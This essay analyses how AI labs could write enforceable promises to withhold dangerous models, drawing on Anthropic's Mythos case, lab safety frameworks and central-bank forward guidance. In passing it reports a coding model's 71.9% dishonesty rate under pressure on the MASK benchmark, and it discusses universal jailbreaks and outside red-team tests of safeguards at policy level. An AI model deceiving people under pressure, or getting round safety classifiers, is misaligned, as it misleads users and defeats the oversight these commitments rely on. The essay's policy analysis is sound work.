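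These readers had some reason to be surprised. Anthropic had written in April that defending the world's infrastructure "might take years", and few people would take "eventual" to mean nine weeks. A week before the release, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had yet to develop the necessary safeguards. It also described Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so outside the blocked subjects, the public received a model at least about as good as the one Anthropic had held back. A hospital that was not a partner and had allowed itself a year for repairs would have had to rely on the classifiers after 63 days. Anthropic thinks universal jailbreaks probably can't be ruled out completely, and the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

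The choice between these readings depends on the words "Claude Mythos Preview". The statement covered that model, and Fable 5 is a different one. If Anthropic had applied it to "Mythos-class models", the June release would have been a breach unless the safeguards were good enough, which people could have disputed. "Do not plan" weakens the statement further, since a plan is not a commitment. The literal reading therefore seems right that Anthropic broke no promise, mainly because it had promised very little. But outsiders' mistake was easy to foresee, and Anthropic could have prevented it by adding a sentence saying that a guarded version might follow within months.

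Anthropic described its own statement inconsistently, so anyone who wanted to hold the company to it would first have had to decide which version counted. In the system card, Anthropic described not releasing the model generally as a decision. On 16 April it said it had stated that it "would keep Claude Mythos Preview's release limited", which sounds like a promise. In June it said it had "hoped to eventually release" such capabilities once the safeguards were strong enough.

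### What the drafter has to settle

A promise to withhold one named model is easy to check, but the lab can avoid it by training another model and giving it a new name. A promise about a class of models is harder to avoid, but the class needs a definition. Anthropic used the term "Mythos-class" in April without defining it. A drafter could define the class by a score on a fixed set of tasks, such as writing working exploits for known software flaws. Defining it by general ability would include many models that are no more dangerous than those already on sale.

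A promise that covers later versions of a model can still leave room for dispute. Google's safety framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher reports that when the Midas Project, a group that tracks such policies, asked for new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the old evaluations applied. Google later added that further safety tests had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggests that Deep Think had already been running on a new model. People can disagree about what counts as a "material increase" and, apparently, about what counts as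 the same model. A drafter can avoid both arguments by applying the promise to any system that reaches the stated score, whatever the company calls it.

The same rule can cover smaller models that the lab trains on the withheld model's outputs, a technique called distillation. The risk management framework from xAI, the developer of the Grok models, describes large-scale copying of a model's reasoning as a highly effective way to reproduce advanced capabilities with far less computing power (xAI, 2025). Labs mostly worry about competitors distilling their models, but a lab that has promised only to withhold the original could distill it and sell the result.

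The promise needs a separate clause for versions with added safeguards, because a test score alone doesn't show whether they are dangerous. Whether Fable 5 passed a test of hacking ability, for example, would depend on whether the testers left its classifiers on. To prohibit a release like Fable 5, the promise should specify the score with the safeguards off. If the lab wants to permit such a release, the promise should say so and give the earliest date it could happen.

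The promise also has to specify what kind of access it rules out. If a lab promises only to keep the weights private, it can still sell access to anyone. If it promises no "general availability", it can still sell access to any number of approved customers, or build the model into a product such as a code scanner, whose users benefit from the model without being able to give it instructions. Neither wording restricts internal use. Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when it announced that the model would not be generally available, and the announcement did not require it to stop. A lab that intends to keep using the model should say so in the promise, since many readers will assume that a model too dangerous to sell is not being used.

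Restricted access can grow until it differs little from general release. Project Glasswing went from about 50 organisations to about 200 in eight weeks, and 9to5Mac (2026) cited a report that the additions included Samsung and NATO. In October Anthropic began letting qualifying security professionals apply for three tiers of access to its most capable models. It expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools. The permitted purposes have also expanded from cybersecurity to include biology. Anthropic said from the start that the programme would expand, so it broke no promise, and there is a good case for giving defenders more help. But a reader in April could not tell how large the group would become. A promise could cap the number of partners, and a published list of them would let people check that the lab had kept to it.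 If a cap seems too rigid, the lab can at least commit to a fixed set of permitted uses and a fixed standard of vetting.

A promise also needs an end date, events that will end it, or both. Words like "eventually" and "for now" specify neither. A minimum period is often the most useful thing a lab can offer defenders, because they can plan repairs around a date without having to judge the lab's safeguards.

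Finally, the promise should name the people who can amend it and set a notice period long enough for anyone relying on it to change their plans. If the lab can publish an amendment and release the model on the same day, the promise binds it to very little. The choice of document can affect both the amendment procedure and the lab's legal obligations. Anthropic noted in the system card that its decision on Mythos Preview did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the statement was not covered by the procedure for publishing changes to that policy. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate and much thinner framework for that purpose, while its more detailed commitments remained voluntary.

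### xAI's honesty threshold

A precise number helps less if the company can decide afterwards when it applies. xAI's framework of 20 August 2025 set "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as its criterion for deployment. The MASK test compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. The criterion contained no exception for coding models or any other kind.

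Six days later xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) gave a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for a coding model that was already available to customers. xAI wrote that the result raised no serious concerns, because it had designed the model for agentic coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The card never mentions the threshold, although Gallagher summarises this reasoning as an argument that the threshold didn't apply. The reasoning is also odd, since xAI says earlier in the card that it ran its usual safety tests, including this one, because people could use the model for general chat.

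A critic on LessWrong objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that the criterion applied "full stop, not conditional on capabilities or use case". That is the natural reading of the sentence. xAI's best defence would have been that, at the start of the framework, it describes its thresholds as ones it "may utilize". Under that wording the limit was always optional, though few people who saw the number would have guessed it.

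xAI could have added the missing exception when it revised the framework in December, but xAI (2025) repeated the threshold unchanged. Gallagher reports that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, came in just under the limit at 49%. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gave a much better figure of 27%, on a modified version of MASK. The change to the test may have been harmless, but the framework had never fixed which version counted, so a company in xAI's position could also meet its limit by changing the questions.

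In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) dropped the numerical threshold. It will now proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", and xAI makes that determination. The company still tests for honesty, and the *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under its new name, SpaceXAI, has a section on a test called MASK-Rectified. The old threshold did not stop xAI from releasing the coding model, but anyone could compare the two documents and see that 71.9 was above the limit of 50. Outsiders can't check in the same way whether the risks are "acceptable".

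OpenAI also relied on a condition that readers had not found in its framework. In February 2026 it classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity, which, according to Gallagher, should have triggered the framework's safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, another outside analyst, found the wording unambiguous. A lab can guard against such claims by stating that the promise has no exceptions beyond those it lists.

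### A vague promise and a tighter one

Suppose a lab writes: "We do not plan to make Model X generally available. We hope to release models of this class once our safeguards are strong enough. For now, we are sharing Model X with selected partners." The table shows this text beside a redraft. The figures are illustrative, and the annex would contain the tests and the reversal conditions.

| Vague promise | Tight redraft | What the lab gives up |
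|---|---|---|
| "We do not plan to" | "For 12 months from today, we will not" | The freedom to change its mind after a bad quarter |
| "make … generally available" | "publish the weights, sell access or build the model into a product, except as stated below." | Income from products that keep the model out of customers' direct reach |
| "Model X" | "This covers Model X and any model of ours that reaches the score in the annex." | Possibly its next flagship, even if customers want it for something harmless |
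| Nothing on derived models | "It includes later versions, models trained on X's outputs and versions with safeguards, if they reach that score with the safeguards off." | Sales of a guarded version like Fable 5 |
| "selected partners" | "Up to 100 organisations, which we will name, may use the model for defensive security only." | Fast expansion, and any partner that insists on secrecy |
| Nothing on internal use | "Our staff may use it for research, but not to train other models." | A quicker route to the next model |
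| "once our safeguards are strong enough" | "We will release it earlier only if a condition in the annex occurs. There are no other exceptions." | The right to judge for itself when the safeguards are good enough |
| Nothing on amendments | "Only our board can amend this text, and no amendment takes effect until 90 days after we publish it." | A quick answer to a rival's launch or to a mistake in the draft |

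If Anthropic had signed the redraft in April 2026, the company would have broken it twice by 9 June, first by expanding to 200 partners and then by releasing Fable 5. The public might not have been better off if the company had kept to it. The June expansion brought in organisations from power, water and healthcare, and Fable 5 gave ordinary users a much stronger model for work unrelated to hacking.

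A lab that expects to do such things should write them into the promise. It could, for example, allow itself to release a guarded version after six months, with 60 days' notice. That restricts the lab much less than a full year's ban on guarded versions, and still gives a hospital a date to work to. The named list of partners and the notice period are also a fairly light burden for a lab that means to keep its word. The clause on internal use may be the heaviest burden, because it slows the lab's own research while competitors carry on with theirs. If the lab doubts it would keep that clause under pressure, it should leave the clause out and tell readers it has done so.

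## Stating in advance what would end the withholding

A reversal condition is an event or test result that a lab names in advance as ending the withholding. It gives the lab some flexibility to respond to changes after it makes the promise, without asking outsiders to take its word. The lab's safeguards may improve, defenders may finish their repairs, or staff may find that the model is less dangerous than they feared. A promise to wait twelve months whatever happens is easy to check, but it forces the lab to ignore any such change in the meantime. If the lab promises only to wait until release is safe, it can act on these changes, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has a good reason to release the model or is making an excuse.

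### When a good reason looks like an excuse

Matthew Canzoneri's *Monetary Policy Games and the Role of Private Information* (1985) studies a central bank that acts on forecasts the public cannot see. When inflation is high, the bank may have made an honest mistake or it may have cheated. If people always accept the bank's explanation, it can cheat and blame the forecast. In Canzoneri's solution, people stop trusting the bank for a while whenever inflation passes a set level. This deters cheating, but trust also sometimes breaks down when the bank has done nothing wrong.

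A lab that releases a withheld model early for good reasons has the same problem. Suppose outsiders think there is a 60% chance that the lab is honest and would release the model early only if its tests cleared it, and a 40% chance that it would look for a pretext. Suppose also that an honest lab's tests would clear the model within six months in 30% of cases, while a lab looking for a pretext would announce that result in 90%. If the lab announces within six months that its tests have cleared the model, outsiders should lower their estimate of the chance that it is honest from 60% to about 33%, even if the announcement is true.

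Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe (2005), in *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy*, asked how much freedom to give a central bank that knows things the public does not. Under fairly general conditions, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, below which the bank can do as it likes. The cap should be tighter when the temptation to inflate is stronger relative to the value of the bank's private knowledge. If the temptation is strong enough, the bank should have no freedom at all.

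A small change to Barro and Gordon's formula shows why a cap works. Let s be the level of access that would be best given what only the lab knows, and let the harm grow with the distance between s and the access π that the lab chooses:

cost = (a/2)(π − s)² − b(π − πᵉ)

A lab with full discretion always opens access too far, by b/a. A fixed rule keeps the lab from giving in to temptation, but it sets the wrong level of access whenever s differs from the rule. Suppose a = 1, b = 4, and s is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The average loss is 8 under full discretion, about 4.2 under a rule fixed at 5, and about 3.7 under a cap of 6. If b is only 1, the best cap rises to 9, and the lab is free to choose most of the time. Once b reaches 5, the best cap is 5, and it is in effect a fixed rule because the lab always opens access up to the cap.

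In a restraint commitment, a cap lets the lab be more cautious than it promised, but never less. The lab can drop a partner or wait another month based on private evidence, because nobody will suspect it of doing so for profit. To loosen its restrictions, it needs evidence that outsiders can see.

### Forecasts and binding promises

Central banks have tried several ways of stating such conditions in their forward guidance, which is what they tell the public about future interest rates. A bank normally fights a recession by cutting its interest rate, but it can't cut much once the rate is near zero. Eggertsson and Woodford (2003) showed in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy* that it can still help by promising to keep rates low even after the recovery has begun. Firms and households borrow according to the rates they expect over several years, so the promise raises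 spending at once. But when the recovery arrives, the bank will already have had the benefit of the extra spending and will want to raise rates to hold down inflation.

According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*, researchers attribute most of the effect of forward guidance to lower expected rates and less uncertainty about them. A lab's promise also works mainly through expectations. Releasing a withheld model is like raising rates for the first time after holding them down, because people make plans around when it will happen.

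Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012), in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, distinguished "Delphic" guidance, which is a forecast, from "Odyssean" guidance, which binds the central bank as Odysseus was bound to the mast. "Rates will stay low for three years" is bad news as a forecast, because it suggests that the bank expects a long slump, but as a promise it encourages people to borrow. A lab that says it expects to withhold a model for a year is likewise telling defenders that adequate safeguards are a year away. Unless it also promises to wait, it gives them a reason to worry without a date they can plan around.

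Most lab statements about release are Delphic, meaning that they give plans or predictions without binding the lab. The statements Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2026 are examples. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, quotes several earlier statements with more binding language. The table classifies some of the 2026 statements and some of the earlier ones.

| Statement | Type | What would break it |
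|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026: no current plans to release Model 2 externally | Delphic | Nothing, since plans can change |
| Anthropic, 2026: an "eventual goal" of deploying Mythos-class models at scale | Delphic | Nothing |
| Google DeepMind, 2024: if safeguards are not ready in time, it would pause "or implement additional protocols" | Mostly Delphic | Doing neither, though almost anything could count as a protocol |
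| OpenAI's first framework: it can deploy only models that it rates "medium" risk or lower after safeguards | Odyssean | Releasing a model that it rates "high" |
| Sixteen companies, 2024: no development or deployment if they cannot keep risks below their thresholds | Odyssean | Going ahead above a threshold, which each company sets for itself |

Odyssean wording binds a lab only until the lab changes it. OpenAI's first framework barred the company from even continuing to develop a model that it still rated "critical" after safeguards. OpenAI later rewrote the framework, and in 2026 it announced a broad release of Astra after finding that the model had reached the critical level in cybersecurity. The two ratings are not quite comparable, because the earlier rule took safeguards into account, but someone relying on the first framework would not have expected the release.

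### Australia's date

In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its main interest rate to 0.25%. It said it would not raise the rate until there was progress towards full employment and it was confident that inflation would stay between 2% and 3%. In October its governor added that he did not expect a rise for at least three years. By February 2021 the Bank was saying it did not expect these conditions to be met "until 2024 at the earliest".

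The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Review of the Yield Target* describes how the Bank backed the date with money. The Bank promised to hold the interest rate on three-year government bonds near 0.25%, later 0.10%, and bought bonds when necessary. From October 2020 the target applied to a bond maturing in April 2024. The whole package worked well at first. The three-year rate fell by 0.24 percentage points to 0.34% on the day of the announcement, and commercial banks later offered fixed-rate mortgages well below their variable rates. By November 2021 fixed-rate loans made up close to 45% of new housing loans.

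Then the economy recovered faster than the Bank had expected. On 27 October 2021, after high inflation figures, the rate on the April 2024 bond rose from 0.16% to 0.21%. The Bank didn't buy bonds to bring it down, and the rate reached 0.78% in the last days of the target. The Bank abandoned the target on 2 November and later called the exit disorderly. It raised the cash rate in May 2022, about twenty months before the start of 2024.

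Strictly speaking, the Bank had promised to wait for certain economic conditions and had only forecast the date. In May 2022 it judged that the economy had met those conditions. Many people still thought it had broken a promise, and the Bank accepts that this seriously damaged its reputation. The year was much easier to remember than the conditions, and the Bank had repeated the year often. It had considered explaining the uncertainty more fully but feared that this would "muddy" the message and weaken its effect. A lab announcing a new model will probably feel the same reluctance to add caveats.

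Nine years earlier, the Bank of England's rate-setting committee had warned in *Monetary policy trade-offs and forward guidance* (2013) that if it gave a date and then changed it, people might think it had gone back on its word. The Australian review concludes that a shorter or less specific period would have been better, and that Australia's central bank should have thought harder about what it would do if things went well. Labs could easily make the same mistake, since a safety team spends its time on how safeguards might fail and may not consider what the company will want if they work sooner than expected.

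A lab can still give a date, since defenders need one to plan around, but it should be a minimum that the lab will keep whatever it learns, and therefore fairly short. The lab should not also forecast when it will release the model, because readers will treat that as a promise too. The Australian bank had more success with a separate bond-purchase programme, which it committed to in short phases. Before each phase ended, it explained what would influence its next decision, and it closed the programme smoothly. A lab could similarly promise to withhold a model for six months at a time and announce well before each period ends whether it will renew the promise.

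### The Federal Reserve's threshold

The Los Angeles Times' *Fed to tie interest rate to job gains* recounts that in August 2011 the US Federal Reserve expected no rate rise until at least mid-2013, then extended this to late 2014 and again to mid-2015. In December 2012 it replaced the date with economic conditions. Beckner, a financial journalist, reported that the Fed now expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, its inflation forecast for one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5%, and the public's longer-term inflation expectations remained stable. Unemployment was then 7.7%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee*.

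The change was meant to leave the expected timing of the first interest rate rise the same. Ben Bernanke, the chairman, said that both the old date and the new threshold pointed to 2015, and 13 of the 19 Federal Reserve policymakers surveyed that month chose that year. But with a threshold, if unemployment fell quickly, investors could revise their expectations themselves, and the Federal Reserve did not have to withdraw a date.

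Unemployment did fall quickly. By early 2014 the Federal Reserve said it would probably keep rates very low well after unemployment reached 6.5%, and in March it dropped the threshold. It didn't raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5%. The Fed had kept its word, because it had promised low rates "at least as long as" unemployment stayed above 6.5%, but the threshold was a poor guide to when rates would rise.

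### Britain's threshold and knockouts

The Bank of England made the most careful attempt to write down its exceptions. In August 2013 the Bank of England (2013) announced that it did not intend to raise its rate from 0.5% at least until unemployment had fallen to 7%. The accompanying document distinguishes three kinds of condition:

- A threshold is the earliest point at which the Bank will consider a rise.
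- A trigger obliges the Bank to raise the rate as soon as the condition is met.
- A knockout cancels the guidance and leaves the Bank free to decide.

The 7% figure was a threshold, so reaching it would not automatically raise interest rates. The Bank rejected an automatic trigger because no single number describes an economy well enough to justify one, though it accepted that a threshold might influence people less.

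The Bank added three knockouts. The guidance would lapse if the rate-setting committee thought inflation in 18 to 24 months was more likely than not to be at least 2.5%, if medium-term inflation expectations were no longer "sufficiently well anchored", or if the Bank's Financial Policy Committee found a serious threat to financial stability that regulators could not contain by other means. Only the inflation knockout contained a number, and it depended on the rate-setting committee's own forecast. Outsiders could check the unemployment rate in a newspaper, but they had to trust the Bank to judge whether a knockout had been triggered.

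The Bank had chosen unemployment because it wanted an indicator that was a good guide to the economy, unlikely to mislead, based on timely and reliable data, and easy to explain. It rejected the total cash value of national output partly because statisticians often revise that figure long afterwards. But unemployment proved misleading anyway. City A.M.'s *Bank of England upgrades growth forecast* reported that the Bank's August forecast had kept unemployment above 7% until summer 2016. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report May 2014* (2014) put the rate at 6.9% for the three months to February 2014, more than two years early.

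Employers had been hiring more people without getting much more output from each of them. The Bank thought the economy still had room to grow, so it left its rate unchanged and issued new guidance with no unemployment figure. Investors hardly reacted. The Bank cut its rate in 2016 and did not raise it until November 2017.

Economists had adjusted their expectations sensibly in the meantime. The Bank of England's *Inflation Report February 2014* (2014) cites a Reuters poll in which they came to expect 7% unemployment about 18 months sooner, but the first rate rise only six months sooner. They had understood that reaching the threshold would not oblige the Bank to act. In surveys, 75% to 90% of companies could pick the guidance from a list, but only about a fifth of households could. Nearly half the companies said the guidance had led them to expect low rates for longer, but between 14% and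 19% said they now expected an earlier rise. The company surveys were voluntary and may have attracted firms that follow the Bank closely.

A lab should expect a similar split among its readers. Security teams at large banks will read the conditions for ending the withholding, while staff at a small clinic may hear only that a dangerous model is coming. Some readers will also treat any list of such conditions as an announcement that release is near.

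The British case also shows the risk of relying on proxies. A lab's safeguards might pass a test because they have improved, or because the test contains only old methods of attack. In the second case, a trigger would require the lab to release a model that it had reason to think was dangerous, while a threshold would let it wait.

A lab needs to be more careful with knockouts, the conditions that cancel a commitment. When a knockout cancelled a central bank's guidance, the bank regained its discretion, and a lab that regained its discretion could release the model. A lab should therefore make it much easier for an exception to prolong the withholding than to shorten it.

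### From GPT-2 to if-then commitments

OpenAI released GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, in stages in 2019. When it announced the model in February, it published only a version with 124 million weights, because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It published versions with 355 million weights in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI used the intervals to study misuse and consult outside researchers.

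In February, OpenAI said it would discuss its strategy again in six months, but it set neither a date nor a test for publishing the full model. When it published the model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That was reasonable to consider, but it would have been a weak condition for publishing. Evidence of misuse is hard to find unless someone looks for it, and few people could misuse a model that OpenAI had not yet published. Because OpenAI had set no standard beforehand, nobody could judge whether November was too early or too late. In any case, two researchers from Brown University had already published their own replica in August.

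In 2023, labs began writing more formal conditions, which the Carnegie primer calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs time to build them. The primer's example is a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The model reaches the "tripwire" if its advice would give the novice a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice. It must also keep the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them, and should not store the model at all if it cannot.

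Researchers can't run the real experiment. They can ask volunteers to do similar laboratory tasks with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive. In 2024 most developers instead gave models questions that were easier than the real task. A model that fails these questions is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Anthropic faced this uncertainty with biology. For this reason, some companies leave a buffer, adding safeguards when the tests suggest that a model is getting close to the tripwire.

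A reversal condition ends the withholding when a test shows that the model is safe, unlike an if-then commitment, which starts restraint when a test shows danger. The difference matters most when the test result is unclear. Under an if-then commitment with no buffer, a lab that can't tell whether its model is dangerous can carry on, so it benefits from not finding out. If the lab has already promised to withhold the model, an unclear result keeps the model withheld, which gives the lab a commercial reason to pay for a better test. It also has a reason to pay for a test that is easier to pass, so outsiders need a say in what the test contains. The primer suggests that early commitments could include an escape clause for when a less careful developer is about to overtake the lab, but conditions that depend on rivals raise other problems.

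### How long a head start should last

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, try to calculate how long a lab should give defenders a new model before everyone else gets it. They use a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and cannot change that move, and the others respond. The lab moves first by choosing the length of the head start. A defender and an attacker then race, in one-week rounds, to patch or exploit the same software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit. The defender has to find it, write a patch, test it and ship it, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker can also find the flaw by studying a shipped patch. Each side's weekly chance of completing a step depends on which model it has.

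Their estimates for two Anthropic models show how a head start can change whether the exploit or the patch comes first. A step with a weekly chance κ takes 1/κ weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, an attacker has a 31% chance of finding a flaw each week and then a 26% chance of writing an exploit, so the two steps take about 7 weeks. A defender with the same model needs about 10 weeks to ship a patch. An attacker with only the older Opus 4.6 needs nearly 12 weeks, so on average the patch comes first, but only by a week or two. Users then take nine weeks to install the patch everywhere.

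Giving each new model to both sides at once does little for defenders. From GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's loss falls only from 13.79 to 13.22 (one unit is the damage from a week's attack on a flaw that nobody has patched). Withholding the model from both sides gives the defender no advantage. For Mythos Preview, the best policy is to give defenders a 24-week head start. Compared with immediate release to everyone, this reduces the defender's loss by 3.48 and lowers the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27.

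Anthropic's release of Fable 5 after 63 days doesn't show that it moved too soon, because Fable 5 had classifiers, whereas attackers in the game get the full model when the head start ends. The figure of 168 days, or 24 weeks, also depends heavily on the assumption that the two sides compete over two flaws. With only one flaw, the best head start is 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on what a delay costs a lab, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. They got the weekly chances from five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, that interpreted benchmark results. When they varied these estimates, some head start remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases. Their results therefore support having a head start much more strongly than they support making it 24 weeks long.

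The game also leaves out rival labs and differences between defenders, so it has no equivalent of a hospital that isn't a partner. The lab in the game cannot change its mind in week ten, so the game doesn't address credibility. That lab also counts the defender's losses in full. A real lab that cared less about them would choose a shorter head start, and Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that this could be shorter than is best for society. Their result can help a lab decide what to promise, but it gives outsiders no reason to expect the lab to keep the promise.

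Attackers can also read the promise. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* presents an economic model that combines head starts with legal liability, in which attackers who expect a repair hurry to strike before it. A lab that publishes how far repairs have progressed should therefore give totals and leave out which systems are still vulnerable. In the same model, the best policy can be withholding, staged access or immediate release, depending on the circumstances, and a shorter head start can be right when wide availability is more valuable.

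### A sample set of conditions

The redrafted promise on Model X allowed release within 12 months only under conditions in an annex. The table gives a possible annex, again with illustrative figures. It would allow early release only for a guarded version, and only if both the safeguards and the repairs pass.

| Sample condition | How the lab could game it | A remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Minimum period.** "Nothing in this annex permits general release in the first 180 days." | Admit thousands of "partners" | Keep the cap on named partners in the main text |
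| **Safeguards.** "After that, we may release a guarded version if outside testers cannot get a working exploit from it on any of 300 unpublished tasks that X can do unguarded." | Retake the test until it passes, or train the safeguards on leaked tasks | Allow two attempts, with new tasks each time, and publish both results |
| **Repairs.** "At least 90% of installations on our published list must also have fixes for the serious flaws that X has found." | List only software that updates itself, or stop looking for flaws | Let defenders write the list, and set a minimum amount of searching |
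| **Tester.** "The body named here will write and run the tests. We will pay it in advance." | Restrict the tester's time, access or right to publish | Guarantee all three by contract, and count an unfinished test as a failure |
| **Notice.** "We will wait 60 days after publishing the final results." | Pass the test, then weaken the safeguards before release | Restart the 60 days after any significant change |
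| **Override to prolong.** "A universal jailbreak or a warning from the tester stops the release until we have fixed the problem." | Avoid looking for jailbreaks, or declare a quick fix sufficient | Let partners report jailbreaks to the tester, which decides when the release can resume |
| **Override to widen access.** "During a major attack that X could help to stop, we may add up to 20 defenders for 30 days." | Call every attack major and keep renewing | Allow it once, and name the defenders afterwards |
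| **Reasons.** "Within 14 days of any decision under this annex, we will publish the results, our reasons and any dissent." | Publish a bland summary and cite security for the gaps | Require a figure for each condition, and let the tester comment publicly |

The limit on attempts matters because each retest gives inadequate safeguards another chance to pass by luck. If that chance is 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one pass is 19% with two independent attempts and 41% with five. A lab that can retest in private and publish only the pass could eventually get almost any safeguards through.

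Even an honest pass would not rule out jailbreaks. If testers fail on all 300 tasks, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence, and attackers can try many thousands of times. The condition on repairs addresses this risk, because a jailbreak does less damage if defenders have already fixed the flaws that the model can find. But X will not have found every flaw, and a later model may find more in the same software.

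Meeting the conditions allows the lab to release the guarded version but doesn't oblige it to. The tester can declare the test out of date, for example when a new kind of jailbreak appears, and the model then stays withheld until there is a better test. An overcautious tester could use this power to block a harmless release for months, but the promise expires after 12 months unless the lab renews it, which limits the damage. Who should certify the results and how to keep that body independent are separate problems.

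A lab that adopted all this would have a long annex that few people outside security teams would read. When the Reserve Bank of Australia added details about wages to explain its inflation condition, many commentators concluded that it had a wage target. The lab's announcement should put the promise in a sentence that is still true when read without the annex, such as "We will not put Model X on general release for at least six months, and we will release it within a year only with safeguards that have passed outside tests." If journalists ask when the lab expects to release the model, the safest answer is to repeat that sentence.

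## Keeping the promise when rivals release

The sample promise on Model X makes no exception for releases by other labs. Suppose that in month five a competitor puts an equally capable model on general release. Withholding Model X now prevents less harm, because attackers can use the competitor's model instead. It also loses the lab more revenue, because customers who would have waited for Model X can sign with the competitor. In the earlier formula for the gain from breaking a promise, (b + c)²/(2a), the harm parameter a falls. If a falls by half, a gain of 18 becomes 36, even if profits stay the same.

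A rival's release reduces the harm from releasing X but does not eliminate it, since the rival's model may have safeguards that X lacks. But outsiders can see in advance that such a release would change the lab's incentives, so they will only partly believe an unconditional promise to withhold X for twelve months. If they think there is a 50% chance that a rival releases within the year, and an 80% chance that the lab would then follow, they should give the promise at most a 60% chance of lasting.

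### Currency pegs and the crisis of 1992

Governments have faced this problem with exchange rates. A government that pegs its currency promises to keep it at a fixed value against another currency. In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1996), the economist Maurice Obstfeld studied pegs with an escape clause, where the government may devalue but suffers a fixed penalty for doing so, such as a damaged reputation. Ideally, the government would use the clause only after a severe shock.

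Keeping the peg does more damage when people expect it to fail. Workers who expect a devaluation to push up prices ask for higher wages beforehand. If the government then holds the rate, those wages make the country's goods expensive abroad and unemployment rises. Investors who expect a devaluation also demand higher interest rates to hold the currency, which makes a recession worse. If enough people doubt the peg, the government does better to give it up, even though it would have kept the peg if they had trusted it.

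Britain joined Europe's exchange-rate mechanism, a system of linked currency pegs, in October 1990 and promised to keep the pound within 6% of 2.95 German marks. Germany then raised its interest rates to control inflation after reunification, and Britain had to keep its rates high during a recession. This was hard on borrowers, because most home loans had variable rates, and investors doubted that any government would put up with it for long. On 16 September 1992 the British authorities raised their main rate from 10% to 12% and announced a rise to 15% for the next day. Investors kept selling pounds, because few believed that Britain could sustain a 15% rate, and the government left the mechanism that evening.

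Ireland's experience is closer to that of a lab with a rival, because Britain's exit made Ireland's promise harder to keep. The Irish government kept its peg that September, but the cheaper pound made Irish goods more expensive in Britain, a major market for Irish exporters. Ireland devalued by 10% at the end of January 1993.

Economists disagree about how much doubt contributed to the crisis. Paul Krugman argued in 1996 that when everyone can see a government's position getting worse, investors will attack as soon as an attack can succeed, so the weak position causes the crisis and doubt adds little. Britain's position was certainly weak. Doubt can probably break a promise that is already under strain, but it is less likely to break one that is easy to keep.

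In the earlier example, the lab would gain $3 billion by releasing early but would lose trust worth $7.6 billion, so it kept its word. Now suppose that everyone is sure it will break its promise. Customers delay orders for its existing models while they wait for the new one, researchers leave for labs that are releasing their work, and rivals bring their own launches forward. If this raises the gain from an early release to $9 billion, the lab breaks a promise that it would have kept if people had trusted it. If the gain rises steadily with doubt, it exceeds the value of the lost trust once outsiders put the chance of a breach above about 77%. If a rival's release raises the gain to $8 billion by itself, the lab breaks its promise even when everyone trusts it.

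### A payoff table for two labs

Two labs that watch each other can get into the same position. Suppose labs A and B have equally capable models and have both promised to withhold them. Each earns $10 billion if both keep their promises. A lab that releases alone earns $2 billion more, after allowing for the trust it loses, and takes $3 billion from the other. If both release, they share the new market and each earns only $1 billion more. Each release also costs each lab $3 billion in expected damage from accidents, misuse and the laws that would follow. The table gives A's result first, in billions of dollars.

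| | B withholds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| **A withholds** | 10, 10 | 4, 9 |
| **A releases** | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

If A expects B to withhold, A earns 10 by withholding and 9 by releasing, so it withholds. If A expects B to release, it earns 4 by withholding and 5 by releasing, so it releases. B reasons the same way. The labs can therefore settle at 10 each or at 5 each, depending on what each expects of the other. With these figures, A will withhold only if it thinks B is more likely than not to withhold.

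If each release costs each lab less than $2 billion, both labs will release regardless of what they expect the other to do. Between $0.5 billion and $2 billion, this is a prisoner's dilemma, because both would be better off if both withheld. Above $4 billion, both will withhold regardless. Trust matters only between $2 billion and $4 billion, where each lab's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

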